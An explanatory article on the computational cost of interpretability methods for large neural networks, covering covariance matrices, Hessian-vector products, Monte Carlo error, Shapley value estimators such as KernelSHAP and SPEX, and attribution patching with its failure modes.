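# The computational cost of attribution and covariance estimation in interpreting large neural networks

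## What attribution and covariance cost to compute, and how sampling reduces the cost

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of their work is attribution, which means giving each input, internal component or training example a number for how much it contributed to an output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for inputs, defines the task more narrowly as splitting one prediction into a contribution from each input feature. It also warns that these contributions are usually not causal effects.

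*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate research communities have been applying the same few techniques to different objects. Attribution to inputs shows which words or pixels an output depended on, which helps with debugging. Attribution to components, such as neurons and attention heads, helps researchers reverse-engineer the network into algorithms that people can follow. Attribution to training examples traces an output back to the data, and people use it to find mislabelled examples or decide what a dataset is worth.

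Many interpretability methods also need a covariance matrix, which records how each pair of quantities varies together. A network's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) are correlated, and they vary far more in some directions than in others. A direction may therefore score highly only because of its scale or its correlation with another direction, and researchers can use the covariance matrix to correct for both. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses covariances within classes of prompts to find directions along which to push a model's activations. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) collects two covariance matrices for a weight matrix, one of the input activations and one of the gradients on the output side. The weight directions with the smallest eigenvalues were more likely to be used in reciting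 memorised text. Influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if one training example had slightly more weight, need the inverse of a related matrix.

### Forward and backward passes

Current language models are transformers, and most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplication by weight matrices. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, takes about two operations per parameter per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this estimate. An exercise in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a model with 64 layers of width 4,096 and 16,384 neurons in the feed-forward part of each layer. This model has roughly 16 billion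 parameters, so a forward pass takes about 32 billion operations per token.

The backward pass computes the gradient of a single number, such as the loss. For each weight matrix, it does two multiplications of the same size as the forward one. The first gives the gradient with respect to the activations, which the preceding layer needs, and the second gives the gradient with respect to the weights. Together they take four operations per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) counts the two multiplications separately in its estimates, because frozen weights need no weight gradient. Scoring inputs or components requires only the activation gradients, so the backward pass takes about as much compute as the forward pass. Scoring training examples also requires the weight gradients, so it takes all four operations.

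These counts leave out the compute attention uses to compare every token with every other, which grows with the square of the context length. For a typical layer shape, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this compute to that of the weight matrices as $T/8D$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the width. At width 4,096, the two are equal at about 33,000 tokens, so the counts are accurate enough for much shorter prompts.

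Computing gradients also takes memory, because the activations from the forward pass have to stay available until the gradient computation reaches their layer. The same guide gives a figure of 84 terabytes for a batch of four million tokens in a 64-layer model of width 8,192, or about 21 megabytes per token. In practice, engineers keep some of the activations and recompute the others, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic.

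### Jacobians and Hessian-vector products

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a network of $L$ layers, the chain rule writes it as a product of one matrix per layer:

$$J = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1$$

Backpropagation computes one row of $J$ at a time without forming the full product. It starts on the left with a row vector that picks out one output, multiplies that vector by $J_L$, multiplies the result by $J_{L-1}$, and so on, so every intermediate result is a vector. Computing all of $J$ for a function with $m$ outputs therefore takes $m$ backward passes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, estimates that this takes $m \cdot c$ times as much computation as evaluating the function, with $c$ typically between 2 and 3. Multiplying from the right instead (forward-mode differentiation) yields one column per pass,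 which is more efficient when there are few inputs.

The backward method is very efficient when a function has a single output. On a test function of 50 variables, the survey found that computing the gradient this way took 1.96 times as long as computing the function, while numerical differencing, which changes the variables one at a time, took 28.6 times as long. But between two layers of width 4,096, neither direction of multiplication reduces the work, because the Jacobian at one token position of one prompt takes 4,096 passes either way. A method that averages Jacobians over a dataset must repeat those passes for every prompt.

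Second derivatives look worse at first. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, is the Jacobian of the gradient and has one row per parameter. But Pearlmutter showed in 1994, in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, how to compute its product with any one vector $v$ exactly, without building the matrix. The product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights $w$ move in the direction $v$:

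$$Hv = \left.\frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla L(w + rv)\right|_{r=0}$$

One forward-mode sweep through the gradient computation gives a Hessian-vector product. *Rod Flow* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly twice as much computation as a gradient, with memory proportional to the number of parameters. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts measured two to three times as much as a gradient in JAX. In PyTorch, it measured four to five times as much for two transformers, perhaps because the functions it used were still immature. Influence functions require the *inverse* Hessian times a vector, and an iterative solver for that needs a new Hessian-vector product at every step.

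### Covariance matrices

Take $N$ samples of $d$ quantities, for example the $d$ activations of a layer at $N$ tokens, and write $x_i$ for the $i$-th sample and $\mu$ for the mean. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^\top$$

Without the subtraction of $\mu$ it is a second-moment matrix, and the costs are the same. Each sample contributes $d^2$ products, so accumulating the sum takes about $Nd^2$ multiplications and as many additions. The result fills $d^2$ numbers. Inverting it, or finding its eigenvectors, takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, with a constant that depends on the algorithm. (The matrix is symmetric, so a careful implementation can save about half of the accumulation and storage.)

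| | $d$ = 4,096 | $d$ = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries, $d^2$ | 16.8 million | 268 million |
| Memory at 4 bytes per entry | 67 MB | 1.07 GB |
| Multiplications for a million samples, $Nd^2$ | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Order of operations to invert, $d^3$ | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ |

Four times the width means 16 times the memory and 64 times the work of inversion, but a single matrix of either size takes little compute compared with running the model. Running the 16-billion-parameter model over the same million tokens takes $3.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and accumulating the larger covariance adds less than 2% to that. Inverting that covariance takes about as many operations as a forward pass over 140 tokens, up to a constant factor. The inversion is also done only once, and *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via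 Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) likewise spreads the work of its eigendecompositions over all later queries.

If a researcher wants one such matrix for every layer, the 64 matrices of width 16,384 hold about 17 billion numbers, as many as the model has parameters, and accumulating them roughly doubles the compute needed for the forward pass. Both results hold for any layer width $D$ when the feed-forward part is gated and has width $4D$, because such a layer has $16D^2$ parameters and the covariance of its $4D$ neurons also has $16D^2$ entries.

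Covariances of *gradients* are far larger, because $d$ is then the number of parameters. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) counts 58 million parameters in a single linear layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ entries in that layer's Hessian. At four bytes each, the entries would take up about 14 petabytes. Inverting the matrix would take on the order of $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, as many as running the whole model over twelve trillion tokens. Nobody computes this matrix; *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) approximates it with a few pairs of small matrices, so memory grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square.

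### What makes each kind of attribution expensive

The compute required can grow with six quantities: layer width, context length, and the numbers of parameters, components, training examples, and queries (outputs to explain). Adding parameters increases the compute needed for every pass.

The compute needed to attribute an output to input tokens grows with context length. Deleting each token of a 1,000-token prompt in turn takes 1,000 forward passes, and each pass takes longer as the prompt grows. Computing one gradient takes about 1/500 as much compute. Deleting tokens one at a time also misses interactions between them, and testing every subset would take $2^{1000}$ runs.

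Attributing an output to components takes a lot of compute because a model has so many of them. The 16-billion-parameter model has 64 × 16,384 feed-forward neurons, just over a million, so switching off each one in turn takes about a million forward passes per prompt. Testing every pair would take about 550 billion.

Attribution to training examples scales with three of the six factors at once: examples, parameters and queries. The direct method retrains the model once for each example, leaving that example out. Gradients avoid the retraining, but each example's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For the 16-billion-parameter model, that is 32 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so storing the gradients of a million examples would take 32 petabytes. Discarding them means going through the training set again for each new batch of queries, which takes about as much computation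 as one full pass of training. Researchers are therefore interested in shortening gradients before storing them, for instance by random projection (multiplying them by a random matrix).

### Monte Carlo sampling and its errors

Many of these quantities are averages over a set too large to go through: all subsets of the input, all prompts of some kind, all training tokens. Monte Carlo sampling replaces the full average with the average of $n$ random draws. If a single draw has standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical error of the estimate is

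$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose that switching off one attention head changes the loss by an amount that varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 100 prompts gives an estimate of the mean change with a typical error of 0.05. Reducing that error tenfold, to 0.005, takes a hundred times as many prompts, or 10,000.

The error of a Monte Carlo estimate shrinks slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. Kennedy (2016), in *Monte Carlo Methods*, points out that the error of Simpson's rule, a standard way to compute the area under a smooth curve, shrinks as $1/n^4$. But Simpson's rule gets worse as dimensions are added, whereas the Monte Carlo rate requires only a finite variance. The Monte Carlo error also doesn't depend on the size of the set being averaged over, so an average over $2^{1000}$ subsets takes no more samples to estimate to the same accuracy than an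 average over a thousand, provided that the samples vary equally much. Some attribution methods are defined as averages. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) defines the attribution map of an image as an average over slightly shifted, rotated and noisy copies of it, and computes the map from a sample of such copies.

The formula assumes independent draws, but a million tokens from a thousand documents are not independent. Sampling also doesn't always save time. *Randomized Matrix Multiplication*, a blog post, estimates a second-moment matrix (up to scale) from a random quarter of the rows of a table with 10,000 rows and 2,500 columns. The exact product took 30 seconds. Five rounds of the sampled version took 37 seconds and still gave a noisy answer. The sampled version was faster only when the rounds ran in parallel, which took 13 seconds. Sampling saves time when a researcher can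 stop early. Using fewer rows of data reduces only the $N$ in $Nd^2$. The matrix still has $d^2$ entries and takes $d^3$ operations to invert, and it has an inverse only if there are more samples than the matrix has rows.

Variance reduction methods lower the sampling error by reducing $\sigma$ instead of adding draws. A simple example is to pair each random draw with its mirror image, so that when one comes out too high the other tends to come out too low. If the two have a correlation of −0.5, the average of the pair has half the variance of the average of two independent draws, the same reduction as doubling the number of draws. Kennedy compares methods by $\sigma^2\tau$, where $\tau$ is the computing time per draw, so a method that halves the variance but triples the time is less efficient. The textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* adds that the largest gains come from exploiting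 the specific features of a problem, not from generic methods.

The errors discussed so far are sampling errors, which shrink with more draws or more data. Structural error comes from a simplifying assumption, such as that a network responds linearly to a change or that two layers do not interact, and more draws do not reduce it. In the attention head example, a linear formula that takes less compute than running the network with the head switched off might overstate the effect by 0.05 on average. With 100 prompts, the sampling error is also 0.05, and the two combine to a typical error of 0.07. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error falls to 0.005, but the total is still about 0.05. Past a few hundred prompts, extra computation would reduce the error more if it went toward a better formula.

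Structural error is also harder to notice than sampling error. The spread of the draws gives a direct estimate of sampling error, and repeating the calculation with new random numbers shows how far the answer moves. If the calculation rests on a wrong assumption, repeating it gives the same wrong answer, with a confidence interval that narrows as more draws are added. Finding structural error requires comparing the estimate with the exact quantity, at least on a model or dataset small enough to make the exact calculation feasible.

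## Shapley values of input features: sampling subsets instead of testing them all

Shapley values average a word's effect over every subset of the other words, which captures interactions that deleting words one at a time misses. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the players are the input features (words, image patches or columns of a table) and the winnings are the model's output.

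Let $v(S)$ be the output when the model sees only the features in the set $S$. With $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$, and the fraction gives every subset size the same total weight. Shapley proved that only this rule meets all four of these conditions: the values add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty one; interchangeable features get equal values; a feature that never changes the output gets zero; and a feature's value in the sum of two games is the sum of its values in each.

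### Three words by hand

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use a review with the phrase "never fails to impress" as their running example. Suppose a sentiment model gives the following scores when the other words are missing (the numbers are invented, and "to" doesn't count as a feature):

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 |
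| never, impress | −1 |
| fails, impress | −1 |
| all three | 3 |

Adding "never" to the empty input changes the score by −1. Adding it to "fails" changes the score by 3, adding it to "impress" by −3, and adding it to both by 4. The weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so

$$\phi_{\text{never}} = -\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{3}{6} - \tfrac{3}{6} + \tfrac{4}{3} = 1$$

The same calculation gives 0.5 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress", and the three values add up to 3, the score of the whole phrase. Deleting one word at a time from the full phrase would give 4, 4 and 2, which add up to 10.

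All three calculations use the same eight scores. In general, $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, and an exact calculation requires the model's output on each one. That is about a million evaluations for 20 features and $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ for 100. For a language model, each evaluation is a forward pass.

### Random orderings

The Shapley value is also an average over orderings of the features. For each ordering, we start with all the features removed, restore them one at a time, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ is restored. The average of this change over all $d!$ orderings is exactly $\phi_i$.

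Sampling $M$ orderings therefore gives an unbiased estimate, which is right on average however small $M$ is. In the example, the six orderings give −1, −1, 3, −3, 4 and 4 for "never", with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. With 100 random orderings, the typical error would be about 0.28. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses this estimator to score the passages in a language model's context, which takes about $Mn$ forward passes for $n$ passages.

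The method uses its evaluations inefficiently, because each one contributes to the estimates for only two features, the one just restored and the one restored next.

### KernelSHAP: a regression over sampled subsets

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses every evaluation to estimate all the features at once. It relies on a 1988 result by Charnes and colleagues, who showed that the Shapley values solve a weighted regression problem:

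$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d} k(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The $\phi_i$ must add up to the model's output with all features minus its output with none. The regression approximates the model by a sum of one number per feature. These numbers are exactly the Shapley values, even when the approximation is very poor. In the example, the fitted sum predicts 2.5 for "never" with "impress", where the true score is −1, but its coefficients of 1, 0.5 and 1.5 are still correct.

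The full regression still has $2^d - 2$ rows. KernelSHAP draws $m$ subsets with probability proportional to $k(S)$, runs the model on each, and solves the regression on those rows alone. Solving it takes on the order of $md^2$ operations, in addition to the model runs. The weights are largest for very small and very large subsets. With 100 features, about a tenth of the draws keep a single feature, which is 25 times the share that keep exactly 50.

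The estimate is slightly biased because the solution inverts a matrix built from the same random draws, but the bias vanishes as $m$ grows. Covert and Lee later proposed an unbiased version, which computes that matrix exactly and samples only the part that depends on the model.

### Pairs and leverage scores

A simple improvement is to also evaluate the complement of every sampled subset, so that a run with only "never" is paired with a run with only "fails" and "impress". This is the mirror-image trick from Monte Carlo sampling, but it works here for a more specific reason. In the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ and the value of the complement of $S$ have equal and opposite coefficients, so adding 10 to both scores would leave all three words' Shapley values unchanged.

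Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, call the part of a subset's value that its complement shares the even component, and the remainder the odd component. They proved that pairing splits the regression into separate fits of the two, so the even component, which doesn't affect the Shapley values, can't affect the estimate either. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves, as a special case, that paired KernelSHAP gives the same answer as a paired regression with an extra term for every pair of features. Paired KernelSHAP therefore recovers the Shapley values exactly if the model has no interactions among three or more features and there are enough samples to determine the fit.

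*Shapley Values* (2025) also proves that paired sampling benefits KernelSHAP. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that the gain isn't guaranteed for regressions in general, since $m$ paired evaluations contain only $m/2$ independent subsets. In their tests with 10,000 evaluations, paired sampling still did better than unpaired sampling on every dataset.

LeverageSHAP, by Musco and Witter, instead samples the regression's subsets by leverage score, which measures how much a row can affect the fitted coefficients. For this regression, that makes every subset size from 1 to $d-1$ equally likely, so with 100 features only about 1% of draws keep a single feature. The estimate still comes from a sampled regression and has a small bias that shrinks with $m$. Pairing doesn't change whether an estimator is unbiased.

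Fumagalli and colleagues compared estimators at a budget of about 100 evaluations per feature. Their method, OddSHAP, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find important interactions among odd numbers of features, then adds those interactions to the regression. The mean squared errors below are comparable only within a column.

| Estimator | Review, 14 tokens | Image, 16 regions | Crime data, 101 features |
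|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | $7.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 36 |
| Random orderings | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.75 |
| OddSHAP | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.13 |

Both unbiased estimators had higher error than both regressions in every column. On the review, LeverageSHAP had about an eighth of the error of random orderings, using 1,440 of the 16,384 possible subsets.

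### How many evaluations are enough

For years KernelSHAP had no guarantee of accuracy at a finite sample size. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, proved one that covers KernelSHAP, its unbiased version and LeverageSHAP. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error allowed in the whole vector of attributions (its Euclidean length) and $\delta$ the allowed probability of exceeding it. For regression with leverage-score sampling, a sufficient number of evaluations is

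$$m = O\!\left(\frac{d\,E}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2} + d\log\frac{d}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $E$ is the weighted squared error of the best additive fit over all the subsets, so it measures how strongly the features interact. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the first term, as usual for Monte Carlo. If the features don't interact, $E$ is zero and only the second term remains. For 100 features and $\delta = 0.05$, that term is about 760 evaluations, times a constant that the bound doesn't specify.

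The bound for the unbiased estimator has the weighted size of the outputs in place of $E$, which is never smaller than $E$. This helps explain why the estimator performs poorly. It has sampling error even on a purely additive model, where regression gives the exact answer.

According to the bounds, sampling with KernelSHAP's own weights takes at most about $\log d$ times as many evaluations as sampling with leverage scores. It can take fewer, by a factor of up to $d/\log d$, when the interactions show up mainly in very small or very large subsets. Chen and colleagues leave open whether interactions in real neural networks follow this pattern. As a compromise, they propose the geometric mean of the two sets of weights, whose bound is at most a constant factor worse than that of leverage scores.

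Nobody can plug numbers into these formulas in practice, because finding $E$ takes all $2^d$ evaluations. Chen and colleagues suggest using the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate instead, by running a large sample once, treating its estimate as the true value, and measuring how far estimates from much smaller samples fall from it.

The experiments covered eight tabular datasets with up to 101 features and two image datasets, MNIST (784 features) and CIFAR-10 (3,072). Regression generally beat the unbiased estimator, and the gap widened with the number of features. Leverage scores did slightly better than the compromise and clearly better than KernelSHAP's weights. But the models were all decision trees or ensembles of them, because an algorithm exists that computes exact Shapley values for trees.

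Results on trees don't always hold for neural networks. Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. Its error was a fiftieth of LeverageSHAP's for a tree model on a cancer dataset, but 21 times LeverageSHAP's for a small transformer on the 14-token review. Ignoring those interactions introduces a structural error that happens to be harmless for trees.

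All these methods choose their subsets without using the outputs computed so far. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses those outputs to update a statistical model of $v$, then chooses each new pair of subsets by how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version of this idea could take hours or days of extra computation. ShapleyOG reduces that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it beats the fixed schemes at equal total time when a few thousand evaluations are enough and each takes at least a tenth of a second, as a forward pass of a large model easily can.

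### Training a second network to predict the attributions

A researcher who wants attributions for 10,000 images would have to repeat the sampling for each one. Amortisation avoids this by training a second network, called an explainer, to predict an input's Shapley values in one pass. It is hard to obtain correct Shapley values for training. FastSHAP, an early method, does not need them because it trains the explainer directly on the KernelSHAP regression objective, sampling new subsets at every step.

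Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, found that very rough answers are good enough. Write $\tilde\phi(x)$ for a noisy estimate of the Shapley values $\phi(x)$ of input $x$, and $g(x)$ for the explainer's prediction. If the estimate is unbiased, the training loss splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-\tilde\phi(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|g(x)-\phi(x)\|^2 + \text{variance of the noise}$$

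The explainer can't change the last term, so the best explainer for noisy labels is also the best one for exact labels. The errors average out across similar inputs, but the explainer would learn any bias in the labels. Noise also slows training. For a linear explainer, Covert and colleagues proved a bound on the excess loss that grows with the variance of the noise and is inversely proportional to the number of training steps.

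They tested this on ImageNette, a small image dataset, with each image divided into 196 patches. The reference values came from KernelSHAP with a million subsets per image. These values are still estimates, since 196 patches have about $10^{59}$ subsets, but at the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rate their error should be about 1/44 of the error with 512 subsets, the setting that gave the noisiest labels they used. Labels from SGD-Shapley, an estimator with a substantial bias, gave poor explainers, as the theory predicts. KernelSHAP isn't strictly unbiased either, but its bias was evidently too small to cause this problem.

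The explainer's error was about as low as that of KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets per image, although its training labels used an order of magnitude fewer. With equal compute, direct estimation used 2,440 subsets per image, while the explainer's labels used 2,257 and the rest of the compute went to training. The explainer was more accurate for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. Training took little compute compared with producing the labels, so it makes sense as a last step whenever someone has already estimated attributions for a whole dataset. The same approach improved estimates of the value of training examples. On CIFAR-10, with five samples per example, it raised the estimates' correlation with the reference from 0.58 to 0.81.

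In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that answer questions about images, where one image can take up more than a thousand tokens. Sampling fresh subsets, as FastSHAP does, would take too much compute because each one requires a forward pass of the large model. They instead compute noisy KernelSHAP labels once and store them. Their explainer takes the large model's activations from halfway through its layers as input, so a new explanation requires two runs of the large model and one of the small explainer. Not counting the runs that produced the labels, this is 187 times faster than KernelSHAP, with little loss of accuracy.

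### Prompts of hundreds of words

Long prompts require many evaluations, and one value per word also can't express how words interact. In the three-word example, "never" and "fails" both get positive values, although each has a negative score alone. The model responds to the pair, which scores 1, while the separate scores add up to −3, so the combination adds 4. Listing all combinations of up to five words to capture such interactions is infeasible for a 1,000-word prompt.

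Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, finds the important combinations without listing them. It writes the output as a sum with one term for each group of words $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

There are $2^n$ such terms for $n$ words, but in language models nearly all of them are close to zero, and the large ones usually involve only a few words. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a method for recovering messages sent over a noisy channel. It then identifies the words in each important group from how the output changes. A simple formula converts the $F(T)$ into Shapley values without running the model again.

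With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs about $3{,}840 \log_2 n$ model runs, or 38,000 for 1,000 words. They measured its faithfulness, which is the share of the variation in the model's output under new random masks that the fitted sum predicts. SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that give each word a single number. In one 128-sentence example, it picked out the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

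Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reached the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs on two tasks. They noticed that when a group of words matters, most of the smaller groups formed by dropping one word matter too. Boosted decision trees learn this nested structure well, so ProxySPEX masks words at random, fits trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the important groups from the trees. Running time fell by less, a factor of about three for a small text model and about five for an image-and-text model. If the important groups aren't nested, the trees fit badly and the groups extracted from them may be wrong.

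Butler and colleagues tested prompts of 256 to 512 words, using 2 to 8 times $n\log_2 n$ model runs. For 512 words that is between 9,200 and 37,000 runs, and the upper end requires processing at least 19 million tokens to explain a single output. Gradient-based attribution needs only a forward and a backward pass, but it relies on a linear approximation. For longer prompts, one practical option is to use larger features, such as the sentences or retrieved passages used in some of these experiments.

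They also report that Shapley values can have a faithfulness below zero on such tasks, which is worse than always predicting the average output. This is less serious than it sounds, because random masks remove about half the words, while the Shapley regression puts most of its weight on inputs that are nearly complete or nearly empty. Still, it means accurate Shapley values can poorly summarize how a language model reacts to missing text.

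*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces the latest method, ProxySHAP. It also fits trees, but computes interactions from them with an exact method that stays tractable as the trees get deeper. On 54 datasets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude, and it works with more than 1,000 features.

ProxySHAP can also correct for the difference between the trees and the real model by estimating the interactions in that difference. This reduces structural error but adds sampling error. For groups of up to $k$ features, the variance of the correction grows like $n^{k-1}/m$. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. On an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower and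 didn't improve the result.

Measuring these errors requires exact Shapley values for comparison, which Thies and colleagues could compute by brute force only for up to 25 features. For more features, they relied on trees and other models with a special structure. For a language model with a prompt of several hundred words, the error in the Shapley values has not been measured, and there are only indirect measures such as faithfulness.

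### How to remove a word

Everything so far takes $v(S)$ as given, but a language model has no natural way to represent a missing word. SPEX and ProxySPEX replace the word with a mask token, while Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues block the model's attention to it. For tabular data, researchers substitute a fixed baseline value or average over values from other rows. Each choice defines a different $v$ and therefore different Shapley values. More sampling only brings an estimate closer to the Shapley values for the chosen $v$.

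The method of removing words can have a large effect. Suppose the scores in the three-word example came from deleting words, so that removing "never" leaves "fails to impress", with a score of −1. If a mask token fills the gap instead, a model may well predict that the missing word is "never" and give a score of 2. Changing that one score lowers the value of "never" from 1 to 0 and raises "fails" from 0.5 to 1, which reverses their order. Both sets of values are exact, so the difference is not due to sampling error. A critic can fairly say that effort spent on better estimators is wasted if the removal method changes the values more than sampling does.

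One reply is that different ways of removing a feature ask different questions. What the model would do without a word is a different question from what it would do if it knew only that some word was there, so there is no reason to expect the answers to agree. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends replacing features with a baseline in language models because the resulting values satisfy a set of axioms about fairness and financial intuition. That is a reason to prefer a baseline in finance, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use or how to remove features in other fields. Chen and colleagues note only that their estimators work for any $v$.

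The main benchmarks can't show whether the choice of removal method usually matters more than sampling error, because Fumagalli and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Covert and colleagues all measured errors against reference values that used the same kind of removal as the estimates. A user can check a particular case by computing the attributions under two kinds of removal and comparing the gap between them with the spread between repeated samples. Good estimators help with this check, because with a few hundred noisy samples the two kinds of disagreement would be hard to tell apart.

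## Attribution patching: replacing one run per component with one gradient

To measure what an attention head or neuron contributes to an output, a researcher has to replace its value with another. Activation patching uses the value that the same component takes on a contrasting prompt. Suppose a model reads "City: Barcelona, Country:" and predicts "Spain". The researcher runs the model on the same text with "Beijing" instead of "Barcelona" and stores the activations. She then reruns the Barcelona prompt, replacing one head's output with its stored value and letting the later layers recompute. If "Spain" becomes less likely, the head was carrying information about the city.

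Write $a$ for the component's activation on the original (clean) prompt, $a+\delta$ for its activation on the contrasting prompt, and $L$ for a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of "Spain". The exact effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = L(a+\delta) - L(a)$$

Measuring each component's effect on a prompt takes a separate forward pass. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) estimates that $n$ prompts and $k$ components require about $nk$ forward passes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts a neuron separately at each token, which gives 2.7 billion components for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B.

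### One gradient for all components

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces all these runs with one gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives $L(a+\delta) \approx L(a) + \delta\cdot\nabla_a L(a)$, so the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta = \delta\cdot\nabla_a L(a)$$

One backward pass on the clean prompt computes the gradient for every component, and one forward pass on each prompt gives the activations. The total is two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

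GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, or 144 heads and 36,864 neurons in all. Exact patching takes 144 forward passes per prompt pair for the heads and 36,864 for the neurons, plus the two runs that supply the activations. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as three forward passes, since it doesn't need weight gradients. It saves a factor of about 49 for the heads and 12,000 for the neurons. (Exact patching can skip the layers before the patch, which roughly halves its cost.)

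Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to attribute outputs to learned features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on one layer's activations, rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Patching a feature moves the activation vector along that direction, and the linear estimate of the resulting change in $L$ is the change in the feature's value times the slope of $L$ in that direction.

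For a dictionary of a million features on one layer of width 4,096 in the 16-billion-parameter model, patching every feature takes a million forward passes. Attribution patching takes the usual three, plus computing the million feature values on each of the two prompts. Computing them once takes about 8 billion operations per token, or a quarter of a forward pass. The total is about 3.5 forward passes, nearly 300,000 times fewer than patching every feature.

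In practice the saving is much smaller, because nearly all features are zero on any given token. A feature that is zero on both prompts has an effect of exactly zero, so it needs no run. If each prompt has 20 tokens with 100 active features per token, at most 4,000 features can differ between the two prompts. Exact patching then takes at most 4,000 runs, about 1,100 times as much compute as attribution patching.

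The linear estimates can be very accurate for features. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested them on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 24,576 features at two layers. Among features with a nontrivial effect, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996. Patching one feature is usually a small change, and linear approximations are accurate for small changes.

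### Where the linear estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturated attention. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. When only one key changes, the weight on its token is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose the score is 8 on the clean prompt, so the weight is 0.9997, and the patched key lowers the score to −2, where the weight is 0.12. The true change in the weight is −0.88. But the slope of the curve at 8 is only 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.003, about 260 times too small.

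The other problem is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

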